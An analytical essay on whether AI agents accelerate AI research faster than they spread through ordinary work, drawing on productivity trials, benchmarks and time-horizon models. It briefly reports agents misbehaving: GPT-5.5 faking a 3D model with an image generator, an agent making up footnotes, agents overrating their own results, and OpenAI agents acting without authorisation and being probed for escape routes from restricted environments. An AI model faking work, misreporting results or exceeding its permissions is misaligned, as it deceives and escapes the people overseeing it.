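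When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, more developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour (METR, February 2026). Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore lacked both the developers and the tasks likely to benefit most, and METR considers its result probably a lower bound.

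Surveys have no such difficulty recruiting enthusiasts, but they depend on self-reports. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier come from METR (2026), whose 349 respondents estimated how much more *value* they produced. When asked how much faster they worked, they gave a median of three times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would never have assigned somebody to do this by hand, so the fixes didn't free up four years for research.

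Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. Two had public work it could examine, and METR was confident both had overstated their gains.

Researchers have also tried to estimate time savings from records of the work itself. METR (2026) studied records of seven staff members using Claude Code and estimated that they finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. Epoch AI asked AI models to judge how long an engineer without AI would need for each change made by 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these judgements, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 included work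 that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat their results as upper bounds, since people would have chosen different work without AI.

Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. The fourfold uplift comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 employees estimated how much more they produced with AI on projects they would have pursued anyway. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

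Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that AI helps only with the coding. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, each kind of work is raised to the power of its share of the time, and the results are multiplied. The researcher's output then rises by

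8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times.

The result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If extra code were of little use without more thinking, researchers would have moved time from coding to thinking. The amount of code could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding far more than eight times faster, and the time saved would have gone into other research.

Kwa gives three plausible reasons the true gain could be lower. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, researchers may ask for code that is barely useful, and they may write more code because it has become fun. The developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, adjusting for this increase lowers the gain to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa's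 central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Using 2.5 instead of the fourfold uplift in the feedback-loop calculation lowers loop strength from 0.56 to about 0.37.

Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on its overall progress is lower still. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, it said the speedup from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress and was concentrated in engineering execution. In its August Risk Report, the company said research had become significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

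Kwa thinks his estimate and Anthropic's are probably compatible, because AI progress also depends on computing power. He cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speedup in AI progress equals the gain in researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. A 2.5-fold gain in output would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a gain of about 3.5-fold would double its pace. On these estimates, agents have already made a real difference inside Anthropic, but a much smaller one than an eightfold increase in code suggests.

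### Code written and products released

Ordinary software companies share many of the laboratories' advantages. Their work is already in code, they can test it automatically, and their staff are used to new tools. If agents produced large gains wherever those conditions held, these companies should be releasing much more software.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The gains were smaller for finished products. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started 50% more projects than those who did not, but made only 30%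 more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, while total use of apps did not rise.

The contrast is greater for lines of code. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 20% more releases and 741% more lines, or 8.4 times as many lines, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that increase into 2.9 times as much output, but these developers made only 1.2 times as many releases. Counting releases probably understates the gain, because a release may contain more than it used to. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to infer much about research from the amount of code.

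Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and higher values mean that more of one can make up for less of the other. At 0.25, extra AI work adds little unless people also do more.

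Kwa argues that the elasticity between code and other research work at Anthropic is probably at least 0.5. At 0.5, his model already implies that AI makes an hour of coding 23 times more productive. At 0.25, AI would have to make it about 270 times more productive to explain the eightfold rise in code, and researchers would be spending under 2% of their time on coding. The two elasticities concern different pairs of inputs, so they need not be equal. But the contrast implies that either AI research turns extra code into results better than ordinary software development does, or many of Anthropic's extra lines add little.

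A software company may have no reason to release twice as many products if its customers don't want them, and a new app can fail because nobody hears of it. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models can use the method itself, without persuading anybody to buy it. The lack of growth in app use is therefore weak evidence that agents don't help laboratories. The human bottlenecks that delay releases are more relevant, because laboratories have them too.

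### Review queues and security pauses

Code review is the clearest example. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automatic review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Anthropic likewise says that human review has become a new bottleneck as staff produce more code. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that once Claude had removed the delay in writing code, review became the new source of delay, and Anthropic responded by having a team of Claude instances do reviews.

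Whether that is good enough depends on what the automatic reviewers miss. Anthropic tested its tool on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so automatic review can catch some bugs that people miss. The test doesn't show that people can safely stop reviewing, because the tool would have missed the other two thirds. Chan and colleagues recommend that laboratories measure, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how well oversight worked in past cases. Both measurements would help to show whether time saved on coding is going into research or into checking what the agents wrote.

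Anthropic also has more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Agents have made it easy to start projects, but somebody still has to choose among them. This limits a laboratory's gains much as a shortage of reviewers does, and hiring more programmers would not help.

Security can be a heavier burden for laboratories than for their customers, because laboratories work with powerful models before anyone knows how to control them. After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI shut down a system it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit the restrictions, much as an ordinary firm must when it connects agents to a protected system.

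OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, slowed some work more than they slowed the laboratory as a whole. In the week after OpenAI tightened them on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI believes researchers moved some training and experiments to models the new rules did not cover. Those models may have been less useful, so steady use of computing power doesn't prove that research continued at the same pace.

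A second incident in September led OpenAI to pause training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then the company had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and had repaired the weaknesses they found. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so liability for outsiders' losses is a problem for laboratories as well as banks.

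The pause lasted only eleven days, but one restriction remains. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This may hinder agents that write code less than agents that shop or book travel, because coding agents can practise on files inside the laboratory while the others need to learn how live websites behave. If so, the restriction could widen the gap between what agents do for researchers and what they do for everyone else.

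## The reply that research needs the same missing abilities

Critics of the laboratory argument doubt that the gap between research agents and other agents can grow very wide. Their reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents have spread slowly chiefly because they lack certain abilities.
2. AI systems need those abilities to automate AI research.
3. Slow uptake is therefore evidence that automated AI research is not near.

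The first premise fails if old software, legal liability or cost explains most of the delay in adoption. The second fails if research doesn't need the abilities that agents lack elsewhere, or if laboratories can supply those abilities for research alone. The conclusion also depends on the missing abilities being hard to acquire, since agents could otherwise gain them as soon as next year.

### Patel on learning at work

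Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, defended the first premise in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that large companies hold back from using language models because it is hard to get human-like labour out of them, not because their management is stodgy. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to do short, text-only jobs for his own programme, such as tidying transcripts and picking out passages to post online. He rated their work five out of ten.

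Patel thinks the main problem is that models lack continual learning, the ability to improve with practice as employees do. A model may pick up his style from his corrections partway through a session, but it loses that understanding by the end. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person does.

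In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel dismisses the usual explanation for slow uptake, that every new technology takes years to spread, as "cope". He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and draw on what its other copies had learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas a firm that had vetted one copy of an AI could start another. He cites the researcher Steven Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks firms would pay trillions for AI labour of the same quality.

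The argument is strongest against the idea that firms merely need practice. At the company with the target of doubling output, practice took about nine months, which is too short to explain a delay of many years. The argument is weaker against liability, because an immigrant accountant can hold a licence and answer for a mistake in court, and an agent can do neither. A missing ability also cannot explain why the largest companies in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents much more often than the others, because both groups can buy the same models. It could still explain why most companies in both groups were not scaling agents.

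Patel applies the same argument to research. Some people who expect a rapid takeoff concede that today's models learn poorly, but say that laboratories only need to train a superhuman AI researcher. They argue that a million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, could then work out how to make AI learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic capacity to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

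The stronger version of this objection is that research itself uses the missing ability. Someone who has watched fifty experiments fail chooses the next one differently, often for reasons they never wrote down. If models can't accumulate that kind of experience, and workarounds such as longer notes don't make up for it, then even a million copies would all be working as beginners. A weaker version says that a system can't invent an ability it lacks. That is doubtful, since people invented aircraft without being able to fly themselves.

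Two forecasters who replied to the June essay accepted much of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought he seriously disagreed with Patel only about continual learning, which he gave even odds of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected a superhuman coder first, and then such rapid progress in algorithms that the remaining problems would be solved within the year. His reply therefore assumes that AI can replace programmers before it can learn on the job, which is a large part of what Patel doubts.

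Ryan Greenblatt gave a reason to believe that assumption in a reply that Zvi also reprints in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that weak on-the-job learning was not what limited most useful AI work. Software agents at the time did worse than people who had three hours for a task, and he blamed general confusion and poor agent skills. He saw the gap in learning as one of degree. Models need more examples than people and are worse at judging their own performance, but they are improving on both counts. He expected fully automated AI research to arrive before AI could match the best human learners. Yet his median date for dramatic change was roughly 2032, so rejecting Patel's diagnosis does not commit anyone to a very short timeline.

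### Erdil and Barnett on the breadth of research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the second premise differently, by examining the tasks researchers do. O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do six of them through abstract reasoning alone, which they take to include writing, mathematics and coding. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The others require people to handle samples, operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues or keep a long project on course. Erdil and Barnett then had a language model, GPT-4.5, classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and concluded that the pattern holds generally.

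They infer from this that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it takes over research. If they are right, broad adoption of agents should be an early sign of automated research, and a lack of adoption would be a reason to think automated research is far off.

However, medical scientists are poor stand-ins for AI researchers. The most important task on the list is handling toxic materials safely, and several others are also lab work. AI research happens on computers, and much of it is coding, which Erdil and Barnett count as reasoning. AI research therefore avoids the physical barrier but still faces the others they name, which are using software through a graphical interface, working with other people and finishing long projects.

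The inference also goes from one ability to another, and adoption may lag behind both. Suppose one new model could do research and accounting equally well. A laboratory could use it for research that week, while accounting firms might spend years settling who is liable for its errors before adopting it. The model would then be used for research before ordinary work, even though Erdil and Barnett were right about what it could do.

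### One ability or several

Critics name several things that agents lack, including reliability, memory, judgment and the ability to learn on the job. Each of these means something different in different kinds of work. The table compares three tasks an agent might take on.

| Task | Feedback | Context | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | A confirmation arrives at once, but it doesn't show whether the traveller will like the trip | The traveller's budget, calendar and tastes, mostly unwritten | A lost fare or a missed meeting, falling on the customer |
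| Closing a company's monthly accounts | The books must balance, but balanced books can still be wrong, and an auditor may find out months later | Contracts, past entries, emails and the company's own conventions | Penalties, misinformed managers and lenders |
| Running a set of model-training experiments | Crashes and scores appear within hours or days, but a good score may have a trivial cause | Code, logs and earlier results, plus what colleagues remember of failed attempts | Usually wasted computing time, sometimes a false conclusion that misdirects later work |

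Accounting requires much more reliability than running experiments does. An agent that completes seven training runs in ten could be very useful if the other three visibly crash and somebody can restart them, but an agent that pays only seven invoices in ten correctly would be a disaster. Accountants could therefore be right to refuse an agent that a laboratory would be right to use, and their refusal would be weak evidence about its value for experiments.

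But accounting and research are alike in that the worst errors in both leave no obvious trace. The books can balance even though somebody has entered an invoice in the wrong month, and a model can score well because the test questions slipped into its training data. Catching such errors requires somebody to distrust a result that has passed every automatic check. If agents spread slowly in accounting because they lack this kind of suspicion, that is evidence about research too, and better evidence than a failed hotel booking.

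A finance department and a research team also both rely heavily on knowledge that employees build up over time, such as why things are done in a certain way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour time horizon means roughly what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, and that an experienced employee could do more.

### How far skill in one field carries over to another

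If a single ability limited agents everywhere, a model that could manage hour-long programming tasks should also manage hour-long tasks in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this using nine existing benchmarks. It used published scores to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Where only a model's overall score was public, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as in its own software tests.

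For programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. For visual computer use, in which an agent operates programs and websites much as a person would, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would take just under two years to reach the level programming had already reached, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag.

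So an agent's trouble with websites in early 2025 was weak evidence about its programming ability, but other weaknesses may not disappear on the same schedule. Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields generally catch up. It also noted that the date when AI research is automated will probably depend on the last skills to be automated. Strong programming would not bring that date forward much if another necessary skill were years behind.

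Computer use improved quickly on short tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark whose tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified.

The same model did far worse on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It has to match receipts against emails and bank records, find employee details in an earlier report, and react to a message that changes the task partway through. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a task counts as complete only if the result passes every checkpoint. At the benchmark's launch, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, the best result of any model. With credit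 for partly finished work, it scored 54.8%.

The reasons the agents failed support the critics' argument more than the low score does. The agents could generally operate the programs and write code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. An agent running experiments could fail in all of these ways even if it never used a graphical interface.

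Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a list of published results, gives 28.25% full completion for an agent from Simular, which helped create the benchmark. It gives 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The developers reported both figures themselves. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes credit for partial work, so it isn't comparable to the original 20.6%. Agents have probably improved a good deal since June, but these figures can't show by how much.

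The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, that freelancers had completed for pay in a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

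Some of that rise probably came from better conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, and the newer ones had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticised their drafts. Even so, after a sixfold rise in less than a year, it is risky to assume that any agent's current failures will last.

Models were no less likely to succeed on the projects that take professionals longer. They still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a professional hours. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one missing ability, such as staying on course through long tasks, holds agents back everywhere.

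Agents tended to overrate their own work across many kinds of project, a weakness that is also relevant to research. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. A judge would have had to open the model file to notice. A laboratory that relied on agents to check other agents' experiments would risk missing similar problems.

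Skill does not fully carry over even between two office professions. In the tax portion of *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, agents prepare professional tax work from client records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8%. The order is reversed for legal work, where GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 26.8%. The tax scores also bear on Patel's bet. Two Anthropic researchers told him in 2025 that they expected agents to do a person's taxes by the end of 2026. The tax test includes estates and international taxation, which are harder than most people's returns, but scores this low give that forecast little support.

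The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry, the best agent passes 45.9%. New models tend to be better than old ones in nearly every field, so progress is partly general. But a model's level in one field poorly predicts its level in another at the same date. Slow uptake in an occupation is useful evidence only if the work there makes similar demands to research.

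### Specialists and researchers

The strongest answer to the critics is that agents' skills are uneven because of what laboratories choose to work on. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the researcher Daniel Paleka argues that every serious laboratory is focused on automating its own work. He sees little point in their automating anything else until AI research is much faster, except to earn money or attract investors. He thinks this is why the only competent agents of 2025 were coding agents. He also expects a year or two in which public models perform well below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best people are busy with tasks related to it. If he is right, an agent's failure to book a trip may be due more to a laboratory's priorities than to the limits of the technology.

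Laboratories also have unusually good material for training agents to do their researchers' work. Paleka lists tasks that take up much of a researcher's day, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing failures, looking for bugs and spotting odd results. Laboratories can produce many examples of these tasks with clear measures of success. They can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it.

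Laboratories may focus on coding for the simpler reason that it is worth more money. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for the engineers and $25 billion for the writers, so a laboratory with no interest in automating research would still train for coding first. This doesn't weaken Paleka's conclusion, since AI's coding ability would be ahead under either explanation.

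Neglect is a less convincing explanation for poor computer use, which laboratories have strong commercial reasons to fix. In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One struggled to copy and paste, and another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. The writer also had Claude Code build a web page for an economic model. The page worked, but many of its forecasts differed greatly from those of the original model, even though the agent had access to it. These were one person's trials, each lasting an hour at most, and the models are now old. Still, the coding agent's mistake looks much like the skipped checks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and it happened in coding, the field that laboratories favour.

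Critics reply that training for the laboratory's own tasks produces a specialist, not a researcher. Patel gives the example of a biologist who told him she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses what makes people useful. Nobody has to build a new training programme for a human employee each time another laboratory prepares its slides differently or the next day's work calls for a different small judgment.

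AI research has an advantage over biology here, because a laboratory has only one profession to cover and can train models for any task that its staff repeat thousands of times. Choosing what to study is harder to train, because researchers do it less often and may not learn for months whether they chose well. Paleka concedes that research involves taste and other intangibles that nobody really knows how to train, but he expects laboratories to try by rewarding models for the results of whole projects, from idea to experiment.

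Patel also points out that laboratories pay to teach models skills such as making a consultant's slides. He argues that this would make little sense if they expected to have an automated researcher soon, because an AI that learned easily could pick up such skills by itself. But a laboratory that expects an automated researcher in two years still has to pay for computing until then, and it can earn money from models that make slides. The spending suggests that laboratories do not expect their models to learn office work unaided in the near future. It is much weaker evidence about what they expect from models trained specifically for research.

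A specialist system could still matter a great deal for timelines. Paleka thinks that laboratories can speed up their researchers considerably by automating the trainable parts of their work, without any new idea in machine learning, though the parts left to people would limit the gain. Erdil and Barnett's inference would not apply to such a system, because a program that excels at writing and running experiments may not be able to do any other job. Laboratories could therefore have an automated coder while accountants and travel agents worked much as before, and the slow pace of adoption would have given almost no warning of it. The critics' reply is stronger for an automated researcher, which would need the same judgment and suspicion that agents seem to lack in other skilled work.

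## Reliability and memory in long research tasks

An agent's reliability on a task is the chance that it completes the task successfully. On a long task, that chance can be small even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. If each step goes right with probability 0.99 and a single mistake ruins the result, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it would complete the 100-step task 90% of the time.

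In practice, many mistakes aren't fatal because an agent can notice and fix them. Fixing nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect on this calculation as making a tenth as many. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

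Checks along the way help even more. On a task of 1,000 steps, again with a 1% chance of error at each, an agent that learns only at the end whether it has succeeded would need about 23,000 attempts on average. If a test checks the work after every ten steps, the agent redoes only the blocks that fail and does about 11% more work than an agent that never errs. Programmers have tests like this for much of their code, but errors compound in the parts of research where nobody can tell until much later that a step went wrong.

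### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

METR measures success over whole tasks, so its figures don't depend on what counts as a step. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model to connect success rates at different task lengths. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then declines with length in the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, an agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

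2^(−*t*/*T*)

Setting this to 0.8 gives *t* = *T* × log₂(1/0.8), so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. METR's May 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3 hours at 80%, while Ord's model predicts at least 5 hours at 80%. (The writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% figure as 4 hours, also below the prediction.) GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies 44 minutes at 80% under Ord's model. METR measured 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

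Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one extra parameter, *k*. The chance of success becomes

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over the course of the task when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and his estimate for people is about 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or about 21 minutes for GPT-5. The table shows the success rates these values imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

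| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The last row matters most for a months-long research project. In that row, agents do far better than they would under a constant failure rate, but much worse than people. Hamilton found that *k* changed little as models improved. Newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but their success rate still falls faster than people's on the longest tasks.

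Estimates of the horizon at very high success rates are even less certain. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while *k* = 0.6 implies about 50 seconds. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well but can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

The failure rate can fall even if agents don't get steadier as they work. If some tasks are beyond them, those attempts will fail early and leave the easier tasks still running. There is some evidence for this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore happen because the model can't do something the task requires, and another attempt won't help.

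### How much the long measurements can bear

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos. Estimates below that point were already very uncertain. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long a person would take on them.

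The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, some doublings may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

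METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

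### The cost of a verified success

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a test requiring only 50% success doesn't measure reliability. He is right for most customers, but a laboratory can often discard failed attempts.

Suppose an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and it succeeds with probability *p*. A laboratory that keeps trying until a result passes the check needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a verified success costs

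(*a* + *c*)/*p*

This assumes that the check is never wrong, that failed attempts do no damage, and that every attempt has the same chance of success.

An agent trying to make a piece of code run faster might use $20 of computing per attempt, plus $1 for an automatic test, and succeed in 30% of attempts. A verified success would then cost $21/0.3, or $70, on average. An engineer who needed four hours at $150 an hour would cost $600. The agent would still be cheaper if only one in 20 attempts succeeded, at $420 per success.

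Suppose the agent proposes changes to a training method, and only a $10,000 training run can show whether a change works. Each verified success then costs ($20 + $10,000)/0.3, or $33,400. For an engineer whose changes take four hours each and work 80% of the time, the figure is ($600 + $10,000)/0.8, or $13,250. The agent's labour is 30 times cheaper per attempt, but its successes cost two and a half times as much, and making the agent free would save only $67 on each. If the check is instead a day of an expert's time, at $1,200, a success costs about $4,070 with the agent and $2,250 with the engineer. When checks are expensive, a laboratory gains much more from making an agent more reliable than from making it cheaper.

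Laboratories can lower these costs by screening ideas on small models first. If a $100 trial passes every good idea and only a tenth of the bad ones, the agent's cost in the training example falls from $33,400 to about $12,700. The engineer can use the same trial, which brings the human cost to about $11,100, so the agent is still more expensive, but the gap has nearly closed. These savings depend on small trials predicting full-scale results, which they don't always do.

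Longer tasks also raise the cost, because they lower *p*. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, argues that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows in proportion to it. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would need 16 attempts on average at a four-hour task. The author concludes that cheaper agents would barely extend the range of tasks worth giving them. This conclusion depends on a constant failure rate. With *k* at 0.6, the agent would need about five attempts. If somebody could check the work every hour, it would need only about two attempts at each part.

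METR has tried to measure this trade-off directly. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

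Those false gains matter because the formula assumes a perfect check. If a test wrongly passes 5% of failures and 30% of the attempts are good, about 90% of the accepted results are genuine, but that share falls to 29% if only 2% of the attempts are good. An agent that tries thousands of unlikely ideas can therefore fill a laboratory's records with improvements that don't exist, and its inflated reports of success would make the real improvements harder to identify.

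People aren't reliable at research either. The speedrun's contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent could therefore compete with them without being right nearly every time.

### A quarter of an hour on real research tasks

Benchmarks suggest that agents can complete tasks that would take a person many hours, but agents do much worse in everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

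In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to estimate an 80% horizon on real tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which released a similar chart. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam calculates that, if the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons still held, the newest models would have 80% horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

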